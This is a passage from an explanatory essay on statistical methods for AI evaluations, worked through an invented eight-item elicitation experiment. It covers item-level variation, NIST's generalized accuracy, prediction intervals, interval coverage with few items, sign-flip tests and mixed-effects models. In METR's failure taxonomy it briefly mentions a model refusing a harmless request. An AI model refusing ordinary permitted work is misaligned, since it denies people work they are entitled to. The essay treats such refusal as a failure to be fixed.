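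One of their reanalyses used scans of 111 people who looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and 3 geometric shapes. The standard analysis found that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded more strongly to faces than to shapes, with a z-value of 26. When Westfall and colleagues allowed for the variation between individual faces and shapes, z fell to 2.8. For angry faces compared with fearful ones, z fell from 3.3 to 0.7. Of 100 brain regions, the number with a clear difference between faces and shapes (z of at least 3) dropped from 59 to 2.

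The fusiform face area, a region known for responding to faces, had the strongest result in the standard analysis, with a z-value of 31, but showed no significant difference in the new one. Its response varied so much from face to face that 20 faces were too few to estimate the average precisely. Similarly, if an elicitation method produces very large gains on a few items and none on the rest, its effect on those items can be beyond doubt while its average effect on new items remains uncertain.

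In simulations by Westfall and colleagues, the standard analysis exaggerated its results more with more participants and less with more stimuli. With at most 64 participants and at least 16 stimuli, its false positive rate reached 65% at a threshold of 5%. Real data followed the same pattern. In one task, the experimenters played the same six stories to nearly everyone, and allowing for variation between stories cut the average z-value by 45%. In another, they picked arithmetic problems for each participant from a pool of more than 7,000, and allowing for variation between problems cut it by only 4%. If no two participants see the same stimulus, the standard analysis is correct, just as the pooled test would be correct for a team that drew a new item for every run.

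Runs of a language model correspond to participants in this comparison, but they are simpler to analyse because repeated runs of one model on one item differ only by chance, while participants differ from one another in lasting ways. An evaluator who tests a single model on independent items can therefore use the new-item calculation above instead of a mixed-effects model.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

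The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in AI 800-3, its February 2026 guidance on AI evaluation. The guidance separates benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a test's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all questions like them. NIST's accompanying summary, *New Report*, describes results from 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages).

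On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Repeated runs can establish that one model does better on those particular questions, even when its advantage is so small compared with the variation between questions that it might disappear on a fresh set. A buyer who chose the higher-scoring model would get the one that is better at GPQA-Diamond, but could be less sure that it is better at science questions in general.

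NIST gives a separate generalized-accuracy interval for each model. If two models answered the same questions, the difference between them is usually more certain than comparing their intervals by eye suggests.

The usual error bar, the standard deviation of the question results divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy. NIST shows how to narrow it, either by running each question several times or by fitting a generalized linear mixed model. The mixed model predicts the chance of a correct answer from the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. It requires more assumptions than a simple average. Some of these can be checked against the data, but eight items would provide very little data for this.

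NIST also estimated the difficulty of each question and found a practical problem with the phrase "questions like these". The difficulty labels assigned by GPQA-Diamond's question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models. A new set with the same mix of labels but more chemistry would therefore look similar to a human but be harder for a language model. An evaluator who makes a new-item claim needs to say what the new items would have in common with the old ones, and the features that matter to a model may not be the ones a person would list.

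### When nobody drew the items at random

Tal Yarkoni, who co-wrote the brain-imaging paper, later extended the argument to psychology as a whole. *The generalizability crisis* argues that psychologists routinely draw broader conclusions than their statistical models allow. They treat participants as random, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly intend their conclusions to hold beyond the ones they used. Yarkoni argues that this inflates false-positive rates and leads to sweeping verbal claims that the data do not support.

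Critics of the article objected that modelling stimuli as random does not make them random. The calculation for new items assumes that the tested items are a random sample from the population of interest, but researchers nearly always choose their items by hand, so the chosen items may differ systematically from the rest. Suppose that items A to H all come from software projects with good automated tests, so that an agent can check its own work. The spread of the eight gains then carries no information about projects without such tests, however the team analyses it. The standard error of 10.3 points does not include the uncertainty about those projects, and adding more items from projects with good tests would not reduce that uncertainty.

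Yarkoni answered the point about hand-picking in an earlier paper with Westfall and Nichols. They count stimuli as random if others could have served the experimenter's purpose just as well, even when the experimenter chose them with great care, as they acknowledge is usual. A study of responses to single-digit numbers that uses all of them has no such alternatives, so its stimuli are fixed, but most studies do have alternatives. On their view, researchers who could have used other items, and who want to draw conclusions about those items, have to allow for the variation between items however they chose the ones they used.

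This answers the critics only in part. It gives a good reason not to use the fixed-set standard error. Hand-picking items does not make their gains vary less, and a team making claims about other items cannot ignore that variation. But it doesn't show that the hand-picked items represent the others, and the critics are right that choosing a different statistical model can't show this either.

If further items resemble A to H as closely as random draws from one source would, the invented team's average gain on such items lies between about −11 and +37 points. Hand-picking items usually adds uncertainty, so the team cannot use it to defend a claim that fails even under this favourable assumption. A partial exception arises if the team deliberately spread its items over several known types of task. The simple formula may then overstate the uncertainty, and an analysis that accounts for the types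 could give a narrower interval.

Even with a significant new-item result, the team would still have to explain how it found its items and why others should resemble them. That explanation would be weak if, for instance, the team had picked items because the baseline failed on them.

The same reasoning applies to everything else the team kept constant. Westfall and colleagues advise researchers to include a random effect for every factor they intend to generalise over. In an evaluation, those factors can include the language model, the agent scaffold and the model that scores the answers. The test models in *AuditBench*, for example, all share one base model. A researcher can use them to estimate how an auditing tool's performance varies across hidden behaviours in that model, but not how it varies across base models.

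## When a method helps some items and not others

The invented method gained 60 points on items D and E and nothing on the other six, so the standard error of its average gain is 10.3 points for a claim about new items but only 3.8 points for a claim about items A to H.

### An average gain and a deviation for each item

The true gain on item i can be written as

gᵢ = γ + δᵢ

Here γ (gamma) is the average gain over all items of this kind, and δᵢ (delta) is item i's true gain minus that average. The deviations average zero. Their variance, τ² (tau squared), measures item-by-method variation, which is how much the true elicitation gain varies from item to item. If τ is zero, the method helps every item equally.

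The team can't observe gᵢ directly. It sees only the gain measured over m runs per arm, which also depends on luck. For one baseline run and one method run, the variance due to luck is b(1 − b) + e(1 − e), where b and e are the item's success rates with the baseline and with the elicitation method. If this variance averages σ² over items, the average falls to σ²/m with m runs per arm.

The observed average over N items is therefore γ, plus the average of N deviations, plus the average of N errors due to luck. If the items are independent draws, and the luck of the runs is unrelated to which items were drawn, the variances add up:

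variance of the average gain = τ²/N + σ²/(Nm)

In the invented data, the eight observed gains have a standard deviation of 29.0 points, or a variance of 842. Run noise accounts for about 118 of that, which leaves 724 for τ² and makes τ about 27 points. Dividing each variance by eight shows that item-by-method variation contributes 90.6 to the variance of the average gain and run noise contributes 14.7. The total is 105.3, and its square root is the standard error of 10.3 points given earlier. Only the run-noise term contains m, so unlimited reruns of the same eight items would still leave a standard error of √90.6, or 9.5 points.

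Education researchers use the same formula for tests taken by people. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, applied it to 75 datasets from 48 randomised trials in education, economics and health. Participants correspond to runs, and test questions to items. When a treatment affects some questions much more than others, adding participants barely improves precision, so a more precise estimate requires more questions. In their most extreme dataset, allowing for this variation more than quadrupled the standard error.

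Gilbert and colleagues also turn the formula round, which gives readers a check they can make without item-level data. The check asks how large τ would have to be for a significant result to stop being significant:

critical τ = √( N × [ (average gain / 1.96)² − (fixed-set standard error)² ] )

For the invented team, this is 15.5 points, or about 11 using the t-distribution for eight items instead of the normal distribution. A reader who thinks the method's gains could plausibly vary that much between tasks should not treat the fixed-set result as evidence about new tasks. The estimated τ here is 27 points, well above both figures.

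### What pairing removes

The variance formula has no term for item difficulty because the team ran both arms on the same items, so subtracting one success rate from the other cancels much of its effect. If the team had run the baseline on eight items and the method on eight others, nothing would cancel. The two success rates have standard errors of 13.6 and 13.4 points, so the standard error of their difference would be 19.1 points instead of 10.3.

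According to Miller, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of the two arms' true success rates, divided by the number of items. In the invented data, the two arms' rates have a correlation of 0.71 across items, and pairing cuts the variance by 71%, from 365 to 105. The percentage matches the correlation because the rates are about equally spread in both arms. Pairing requires no extra runs, since the team has to run both arms anyway.

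Pairing does not cancel the deviations δᵢ, because they are themselves differences between the arms. They can matter even on a fairly large test. Miller gives an example with 198 questions, across which the true difference between two models has a variance of 1/9, or a standard deviation of 33 points. With one run per question, the smallest average difference that the test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points. Ten runs per question lower this to 7.5, and by the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6. The best way to divide a budget between new items and further runs therefore depends on the sizes of τ² and σ².

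### Gains that rest on one or two items

Before fitting any model, a team can check how concentrated a gain is by recalculating the average with one item left out at a time. If every item gained the same amount, leaving one out would not change the average. The invented team's average gain falls from 13.1 to 6.4 points without item D, and by the same amount without item E. Leaving out any of the other six items raises it to between 15 and 16 points. Without both D and E, the average is a loss of 2.5 points.

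If D and E came from the same codebase, dropping them together would be the right check, because a team drawing fresh items would either find that codebase or miss it.

*Heterogeneity of item-treatment interactions masks complexity and generalizability in randomized controlled trials* (Ahmed, Bertling and colleagues, 2023) applied this analysis to 15 trials of educational programmes in low- and middle-income countries, with 84 tests and 2,119 items. In one trial, the programme raised scores by 0.11 standard deviations (p = 0.036). Removing one item from the test reduced the effect to 0.066, so that item accounted for 37% of it. Across all the tests, the effect on 25% of items differed significantly from the effect on the rest of their test, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

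Leaving items out can also change how we interpret a null result. Ahmed and colleagues compare two programmes with average effects near zero. The first gave children eyeglasses, and its effect was close to zero on every item. The second gave schools grants and paid teachers according to their pupils' results, and its effect varied widely across items. Without the two items on which it did worst, the second programme might have shown a significant benefit. The researchers could therefore be fairly confident that the eyeglasses would show no effect on another set of similar items, but they could not be as sure about the second programme.

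They then simulated how the estimated effects would vary if the researchers had used other items with the same spread of sensitivities. With this variation included, the intervals for 12 of 29 significant effects contained zero. That count may be somewhat too high, because the simulation resampled estimated sensitivities, and part of the spread in those estimates is noise from the limited number of students. The invented team would overstate its uncertainty in the same way if it used the 29.0-point spread of its observed gains as the spread of the true gains, which is about 27 points.

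A leave-one-out result can show that a gain depends on a few items, but it is not a corrected estimate, because dropping the most favourable items always lowers the average. The loss of 2.5 points without D and E does not predict the result on new items, since nothing suggests that new items would all resemble the other six.

### The average gain and the gain on the next item

The 95% confidence interval of −11 to +37 points concerns γ, the average over all items of this kind. Someone with one new task needs to know what the method will do on that task, which calls for a prediction interval. Two things are uncertain here: the average itself, and how far the new item will depart from it. If s is the standard deviation of the observed gains, the interval is

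average gain ± t × √( s² + s²/N )

With s = 29.0, N = 8 and t = 2.36, the invented team gets about −60 to +86 points.

This is the interval for the gain the team would measure on a ninth item in another 20 runs per arm. The interval for the item's true gain uses τ² in place of the first s² and is slightly narrower, at −55 to +81. *Precision Mental Health* (2025), which applies prediction intervals to trials of depression treatments, follows a recommendation to use two fewer degrees of freedom than there are trials, because both the average and the spread are estimated from the data. With that convention, the interval in this invented example would be −57 to +84. Under any of these choices, eight such items provide very little information about the ninth.

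As the number of items N grows, the confidence interval shrinks towards a single value, but the prediction interval never becomes narrower than γ ± 1.96τ. With the averages and spreads of the invented data, that would be about −40 to +66 points. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, describe the same contrast in medicine, where a large trial can establish that a treatment works on average and still leave its effect on a given patient uncertain. Each patient in a trial normally receives only one of the two treatments, whereas evaluators can run both arms on the new item and measure its gain instead of predicting it.

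*Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both intervals with data from 24 placebo-controlled trials of these antidepressants, in which doctors rated the symptoms of 5,313 patients on a 17-item scale. The average effect was −0.204 on the model's logarithmic scale, where negative numbers mean fewer symptoms. The standard error was 0.027 assuming that the drugs affect all 17 symptoms equally, and 0.052 without that assumption. The average benefit is clear even with the larger error. But the 95% prediction interval for a symptom not on the 17-item scale ran from −0.58 to +0.17, so the drugs could make some other symptom of depression worse.

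These intervals assume that the deviations follow a normal distribution, but in the invented data they do not. Under a normal distribution centred on 13 points, a gain of about 13 would be the most likely outcome, and a loss of 30 would be as likely as a gain of 56. But no item's gain was close to 13 points, and no item lost more than 5. The ends of the interval are also impossible for most items, because only an item with a baseline success rate of 14% or less can gain 86 points.

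A better description of the data is that the method helped a lot on two of the eight items. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of such items is 3% to 65%, though the team decided what counted as helping a lot after seeing the results.

The team can also predict the next gain without assuming a shape for the distribution of gains. If the ninth item comes from the same source as the first eight, each of the nine is equally likely to have the largest gain or the smallest. The ninth therefore falls outside the range of the others at most two times in nine, so the next measured gain has at least a 7 in 9 chance (about 78%) of falling between −5 and +60 points. To reach 95% with this method, a team needs 39 items.

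### Floors and ceilings

Some variation in gains arises even when a method does the same thing to every item. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so an item that the baseline nearly always solves has little room to improve. An item may also be so hard that a real improvement still leaves its success rate close to zero.

Statisticians often model success on the scale of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4. Suppose a method multiplies the odds by 4 on every item, which adds the same constant, about 1.39, to the logarithm of the odds. The gains in percentage points are far from constant:

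| Baseline success rate | Success rate with the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.9 points |
| 5% | 17.4% | 12.4 points |
| 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 95% | 98.7% | 3.7 points |

An evaluator who tested this method on items of middling difficulty would report a gain of 30 points. A colleague who tested it on a set that the baseline already solves 95% of the time would find a gain of less than 4 points and might conclude that the method had failed to generalise, even though its effect on the odds of success was the same. Because the gain in points depends partly on the items' difficulty, an evaluator needs to know the baseline's success rate on new items to predict the gain there.

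Floors and ceilings do not explain most of the variation in the invented data, so most of it is real. On items D and E, the method multiplied the odds of success by 21. A could not improve because the baseline always solved it, and B could gain at most 10 points. G is ambiguous. If its true baseline rate were 0.1%, the same multiplier would raise it to only about 2%, and 20 runs would miss that improvement about two times in three. But C, F and H had plenty of room to improve and did not improve at all. The same multiplier would have raised H from 45% to about 95%, and even F from 5% to about 53%.

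Trials of people support the same conclusion. Gilbert et al. and Ahmed et al. both fitted models on the log-odds scale, where a uniform effect would appear as a constant shift, and still found that the effect differed greatly between items in many datasets.

### Why a method helps where it does

In education and medicine, which items a treatment helps often depends on what it acts on. A course on fractions will improve answers to questions about fractions but not to the rest of a mathematics test. Training pupils to eliminate wrong options helps them with multiple-choice questions but not with open ones. By contrast, in one of the trials that Gilbert and colleagues reanalysed, a mask-wearing policy had almost the same effect on every symptom of COVID-19, plausibly because masks prevent the infection that causes them all.

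Such explanations can account for much of τ². In the antidepressant data, six items long regarded as the core of depression, including low mood and guilt, responded more strongly than the other eleven. This distinction alone explained half of the variation between items. The drugs can also cause insomnia, loss of appetite and sexual problems, which the rating scale counts as symptoms of depression. A treatment can therefore help with the illness while worsening the scores on some items.

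In its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, METR proposed classifying an AI agent's failures by what it would take to fix them. This classification can be used to predict which gains should carry over.

Spurious failures have little to do with the model's capabilities. For example, the agent's code may cut off the end of the task instructions, or the model may refuse a harmless request or submit an answer without checking it, even though most of its budget is left. A bug fix or a small amount of training removes the problem, and METR expects a fix that works on one set of tasks to work on nearly all others.

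Tradeoffs are also easy to fix for any given task, but the fix may hurt performance on other tasks. An agent that checks every step avoids mistakes on short tasks but runs out of budget on long ones. METR's other examples include an agent that relies too heavily on one tool, and a summary of earlier work that is either too terse to be useful or so long that it fills the model's context.

A model's real failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept or losing track of information from earlier in the task, have no obvious remedy. Better elicitation may or may not help.

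It can be hard to tell which failures are spurious. METR counts bugs as spurious, but it treats a browsing tool's failure to display part of a web page that the agent needs as a tradeoff, even though this looks like a bug. Its reason is that a developer could write special code for that one page and gain nothing on other sites. To identify spurious failures in a model's behaviour, METR suggests checking whether an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct them, and whether they recur in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that a task should be easier than it is.

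Suppose the invented team reads its transcripts and finds that the baseline's program cut off long instructions, which only D and E had. The team could then predict that the method, which delivers the instructions in full, will help on other tasks with long instructions and make no difference to the rest. Even if this fix for a spurious failure works on every task with long instructions, the average gain on a new set would still depend on what share of its tasks have them.

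If the method instead succeeded on D and E by making the agent check its work more thoroughly, the small losses on B, C and H would deserve a closer look. The agent had only one fewer success in 20 runs on each, which could easily be luck, but a tradeoff would also produce losses, and they could be much larger on longer tasks. The success rates would be the same under either explanation, so the team has to read the transcripts to tell them apart.

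METR had not yet run a full evaluation along these lines or confirmed by experiment that the classification's three types are natural groups that respond to fixes as described, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". One could test the classification directly by sorting the failures on one set of items, fixing them, and then measuring the gains on new items where the same failures occur. Fixes for spurious failures should help on nearly all of those items, while fixes for tradeoffs should make the agent do worse on some items it used to solve.

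Research on prompts offers indirect evidence that many prompt changes are tradeoffs. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found it hard to know in advance whether a particular way of prompting would help or harm a model's answer to a given question. Their *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025) used 198 difficult science questions and 100 engineering questions, and again found that rewording the prompt could dramatically change the results on single questions, with no reliable way to predict which would benefit. But comparing prompts cannot by itself show why a given question was affected.

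Part of any swing on a single item is luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% on each of 198 questions with either of two prompts, and an evaluator runs each prompt 20 times per question. The largest difference between the prompts on any one question would typically exceed 40 percentage points. Before looking for the cause of an item's unusual gain, an evaluator should rerun that item under both conditions and check whether the gain persists.

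## Which statistical methods hold up with few items

The new-item interval for the invented team's gain, −11 to +37 points, is exact only if gains are normally distributed, and these are not. The central limit theorem would make this harmless with hundreds of items, but we can't rely on it with eight.

Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Measuring coverage requires simulated data, because the researcher knows the true value only in a simulation.

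### Intervals for a success rate

Bowyer and colleagues simulated small evaluations with one run per item. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They then computed intervals by several methods, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

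The usual 95% interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, covered the true rate much less than 95% of the time with few items. Much of the shortfall comes from perfect and zero scores. If a model solves every item or none, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and misses the true rate. When all true rates are equally likely, all scores from 0 to n are equally likely too. With 10 items, two of the eleven possible scores are 0 and 10, so the interval can cover the true rate at most 9 times in 11, or 82%. The intervals for the other nine scores sometimes miss as well, which lowers coverage to about 77%. With three items, coverage is about 50%.

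These figures depend on how often the true rate is extreme. For a model whose true rate is exactly 50%, the same interval covers it 89% of the time with 10 items. But evaluators often see extreme scores in practice. Bowyer and colleagues give an example from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Its 20-question test asks a model to spell out strings with 26 tools, one for each letter. The normal intervals for some models ran past 0% or 100%, and others had zero width.

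The bootstrap did no better. This method draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, recomputes the average each time (10,000 times in this study) and takes the middle 95% of those averages as the interval. It can only reuse the observed results, so if all ten items succeeded, every new sample consists of successes. For the invented team's eight gains, the bootstrap gives an interval of about −3 to +36 points. Its lower end is much closer to zero than the t-interval's −11, because no resample can include an item on which the method lost more than 5 points.

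Two other methods had good coverage even with few items. The Wilson interval asks which true rates would make the observed rate unsurprising, and uses each candidate rate, not the observed one, to calculate the standard error. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, observed rate p and n results, its ends are

[ p + z²/2n ± (z/2n) √( 4np(1 − p) + z² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

The z² inside the square root keeps the Wilson interval's width above zero when p is 0 or 1. The baseline solved item A in all 20 runs, so the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

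The other is a Bayesian method. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior, which describes what is plausible afterwards. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally plausible. After S successes in n results, the posterior is a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S. Its middle 95% is the interval. For item A it also starts at 84%. (The Clopper–Pearson interval, the "exact" one, guarantees at least the stated coverage but is usually wider than it needs to be.)

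The main simulation favoured the Bayesian method, because the researchers drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. They also tried three other distributions, in which the true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. With these, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem shrank fairly quickly as the number of items grew.

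However, neither method corrects for dependence between runs. If the hypothetical team applies the Wilson formula to its 160 baseline runs, it gets an interval of 35% to 50%, which is almost identical to the pooled normal interval. The Wilson interval is suitable for the runs of a single item, or for one run on each of several independent items.

### Intervals for a gain

When two models or methods each answer the same items once, each item is a win for one side or a tie. Bowyer and colleagues found that the normal interval for the difference again had poor coverage in small samples, as did the bootstrap. They recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the pairing.

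In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested a wider range of methods on sets of 15 to 100 items, using both invented distributions and random subsets of real benchmark results. One was an older, simpler method by the statisticians Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary win for each side and then applies the normal formula. It had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method, controlled false positives better and ran much faster. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method gets worse above about 125 items. One possible reason is that it draws its 10,000 samples from the prior, and few of them land near the answer once the data are precise.

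The two studies agree on the bootstrap. In Arawjo's simulations, its intervals contained the true value less often than intended in nearly every setting. On paired successes and failures, none of its variants reached the intended coverage even at 100 items. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, held up on graded scores, but its coverage rose above the intended level as the sample grew.

Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so the invented team would get no result from it. He calls this cutoff loosely informed by the simulations, in which controlling false positives without losing power was hardest at 15 items. His published validation also covers only one run per item, so it does not show how best to analyse an experiment like the invented one, with 20 runs per arm.

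The t-distribution partly corrects the normal interval by widening it for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues found that it improved coverage when two models answered separate sets of questions, but they dismissed it because the intervals were often wider than 1 (100 percentage points) in the smallest samples. They argue that an interval from 0 to 1 would be no wider and would always contain the true value. That is true for a success rate, but a difference between two rates can lie anywhere from −1 to +1, so an interval somewhat wider than 1 still excludes some possible values. Very wide intervals are also appropriate for a sample of three items, which provides little information.

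### When there are few clusters

Clustered standard errors, which account for items that succeed or fail together, are reliable only with many clusters. Bowyer and colleagues tested them on 2, 6, 20 and 60 clusters of five items each (10 to 300 items in total). The clustered intervals were better than intervals that ignored the clusters, but their coverage was still too low when there were few clusters.

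For example, with two clusters, the formula estimates the variation between clusters from a single difference, the gap between the two cluster averages. If both passages happen to be equally easy, the gap is near zero and the interval is tiny, even if passages in general vary widely. Even if cluster averages followed a normal distribution, a nominal 95% clustered interval would contain the true value only about 60% of the time with two equal clusters and 87% with six. Using the t-distribution and dividing by one less than the number of clusters would correct this, but with two clusters the multiplier is 12.7 instead of 1.96, and the interval would usually be too wide to be useful.

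The only method that had the right coverage at every size was a Bayesian model built for clusters, the beta-binomial model. It describes how the data arise in three steps:

1. The language model has an overall success rate θ.
2. Each cluster receives its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ. A number d controls how tightly the cluster rates gather around θ.
3. Within a cluster, each item succeeds independently at that cluster's rate.

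The number of successes in a cluster then follows a beta-binomial distribution, which has the same average as the binomial but a larger spread because the clusters differ. The intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(1 + d), so a small d means that results within a cluster are nearly alike. To fit the model, Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 random pairs of θ and d from the prior, weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts, and compute the interval for θ from the weighted sample.

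The model also works for repeated runs if each item is treated as a cluster. The baseline arm has a ρ of about 0.54 to 0.58, which corresponds to a d of about 0.8. At such a low d the beta distribution is U-shaped, so most items have success rates near 0% or 100%. With the priors that Bowyer and colleagues use, the 95% interval for the baseline's success rate on new items is roughly 24% to 69%. The t-interval from the eight item averages is 10% to 75%. Both intervals use the same eight items, so the first is narrower because of the assumption that item success rates follow a beta distribution.

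The prior on d also matters. Bowyer and colleagues give d an exponential distribution with mean 1, which makes ρ likely to be high, with a median of 0.59 and a 95% probability of falling between 0.21 and 0.98. The prior probability that ρ is 0.1 or less is about 1 in 8,000, yet Miller's results for the reading test RACE-H imply a correlation of about 0.1. The data would override the prior with 60 clusters but could not with two. Coverage was good in this simulation because its data came from the same distribution as the prior.

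### Flipping the signs of the gains

A permutation test avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution. If the method makes no difference on any item, the labels "baseline" and "method" are interchangeable. Swapping them on an item turns a gain of +60 into −60, so both were equally likely. The sign-flip test therefore computes the average gain for every possible combination of signs, and the p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

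In the invented data, items A, F and G have gains of zero, so flipping their signs changes nothing. The other five gains are −5, −5, +60, +60 and −5, which add up to 105. There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. If the gains on D and E are both positive, the total is between 105 and 135, depending on the signs of the three small gains. If both are negative, it is between −135 and −105. If they differ, it is between −15 and 15. So 16 of the 32 combinations give a total at least as far from zero as the observed 105, and p = 0.5.

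The t-test gave a p-value of 0.24 for the same gains. The sign-flip test gives a higher one because its result depends entirely on whether the two large gains have the same sign, which happens in half of all random sign flips. Further runs on D and E would not change this.

The test can also use ranks, counting the smallest gain as 1, the next as 2, and so on. This is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Arawjo recommends for comparing two conditions on graded scores. The ranks reduce the influence of D and E, and p rises to 0.63.

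A sign-flip test has a lower limit on its p-value. With n untied items, the most extreme result is that all n gains have the same sign, and only two of the 2ⁿ combinations do. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

2 / 2ⁿ

| Untied items, all won by the method | Smallest two-sided p-value | Exact 95% interval for the share of items helped |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 29% to 100% |
| 5 | 0.063 | 48% to 100% |
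| 6 | 0.031 | 54% to 100% |
| 8 | 0.008 | 63% to 100% |

Five wins in five cannot give a p-value as low as 0.05, however large the gains. This is reasonable because, as the interval in the last column shows, beating the baseline on all five test models is still consistent with a method that helps on slightly less than half of such models. The invented team has only five untied items, so no pattern of gains could have given a significant result. A one-sided test would halve the p-value, to 0.031 for five wins, but it is legitimate only if the team committed to it in advance and would have treated a harmful effect the same as no effect.

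The sign-flip test is exact for the hypothesis that the method changes nothing on any item. For a claim about new items, the hypothesis is instead that the average gain over all such items is zero, and testing this also requires the gains to be symmetric around zero. Suppose a method lowers scores by 5 points on twelve of every thirteen items and raises them by 60 on the thirteenth, so its average gain is zero. A team that draws eight items will miss the rare large gain 53% of the time. It will then see eight losses and, with enough runs to measure them accurately, report a significant harm (p = 0.008). The t-test would make the same mistake, and no analysis of those eight results could reveal the missing kind of item.

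### Models that give each item its own gain

The calculations so far reduce each item to one number, its gain. A mixed-effects model works on the individual runs instead. For the elicitation experiment, a suitable model is

log-odds of success on item i = α + uᵢ + (β + vᵢ)x

where x is 0 for a baseline run and 1 for a run with the method. The baseline's log-odds on an average item are α, and uᵢ is the amount by which item i is easier or harder. The average gain on the log-odds scale is β, and vᵢ is the amount by which the gain on item i differs from it. The model treats the uᵢ and vᵢ as draws from normal distributions and estimates how spread out they are. Statisticians call uᵢ a random intercept and vᵢ a random slope.

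NIST recommends this family of models for generalized accuracy. Here it is extended from one success rate to a comparison. Working on the log-odds scale keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, and the model can handle items that have different numbers of runs. If every item has the same number of runs, averaging each item's runs first loses nothing when the aim is a simple average gain in percentage points.

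For a claim about new items, the model must include vᵢ. Without it, the model allows items to differ in difficulty but assumes that the method multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. The standard error of β then reflects only run noise and shrinks as runs are added. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which is simpler and makes the same assumption, gives p = 0.002 on the invented data. An analyst could therefore report a "mixed-effects model with random effects for items" and still have a result that applies only to the eight items tested.

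Mandujano Reyes shows with real data how much the standard error can depend on the terms in a mixed model. He compared six open language models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. His first mixed model had a random intercept for subject only, and the standard error of the gap between two language models was 1.57 points, about the same as if they had answered different questions. Adding an intercept for each question lowered it to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 of a typical paired test. A subject's difficulty hardly affects the gap, because all six language models were tested on every subject. The first mixed model had left out the pairing by question, which is what makes the comparison precise.

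Five of the 15 pairs of models differed at the 5% level in ordinary paired tests, and three still did after correction for the 15 comparisons. Two of those three differences remained significant in the fuller mixed model, and the third missed the cutoff of 0.0033 with a p-value of 0.0034.

Neither of Mandujano Reyes's mixed models allows the gap between two language models to vary from subject to subject. They also leave out variation in the gap between individual questions, but this does no harm because each model answered each question once, so the residual noise includes that variation. But if one model is better at law and another at chemistry, the standard error does not account for that. *Resolution Diagnostics* found such patterns on the full MMLU-Pro test. With about 107 questions per subject, as in Mandujano Reyes's sample, the within-subject correlation it found for the median pair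 of models would hardly change a standard error, but the correlation of 0.036 it found for one pair would more than double it. To extend his results beyond these 14 subjects, Mandujano Reyes would need a random slope for subject.

### Sharing information between items

The UK AI Security Institute has developed Bayesian software for models of this kind. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluation data as a hierarchy of repeated runs within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains, usually for several language models at once. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates all levels together and puts a prior on every unknown, including the spreads. Luettgau and colleagues present the method as suitable for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where they consider t-tests unreliable.

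The benefit comes from partial pooling. The model moves each item's estimate towards the average, further when the item's own data are noisy and less when items truly differ a lot. In the invented data, item-by-method variation makes up 86% of the spread of the observed gains, so a simple hierarchical model would keep 86% of each item's distance from the average of 13.1 points. Its estimate for item D falls from 60 to about 53 points, which is sensible because D and E have the largest gains partly through luck. But its estimate for item A rises from 0 to about 2 points, although the baseline already succeeds every time on A. Modelling log-odds would keep A's estimate within bounds but would still assume normally distributed gains.

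*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models, including *HiBayES*, with simpler methods such as ordinary intervals, a bootstrap over items and a bootstrap over clusters. On an agent benchmark, the researchers estimated how much extra reasoning helped, using different amounts of the data. The Bayesian estimates changed a quarter as much as those of the cluster bootstrap. This is useful evidence that the Bayesian estimates are stable, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. A prior that strongly favours one answer also gives stable estimates when data are scarce, because the data have little influence on them.

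### How much structure a small data set can bear

To avoid the danger of leaving out random slopes, Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily advised psychologists in 2013 to include every one that the design allows and to simplify the model only if the software failed to fit it. Their advice to "keep it maximal" became a standard that journals and reviewers enforced.

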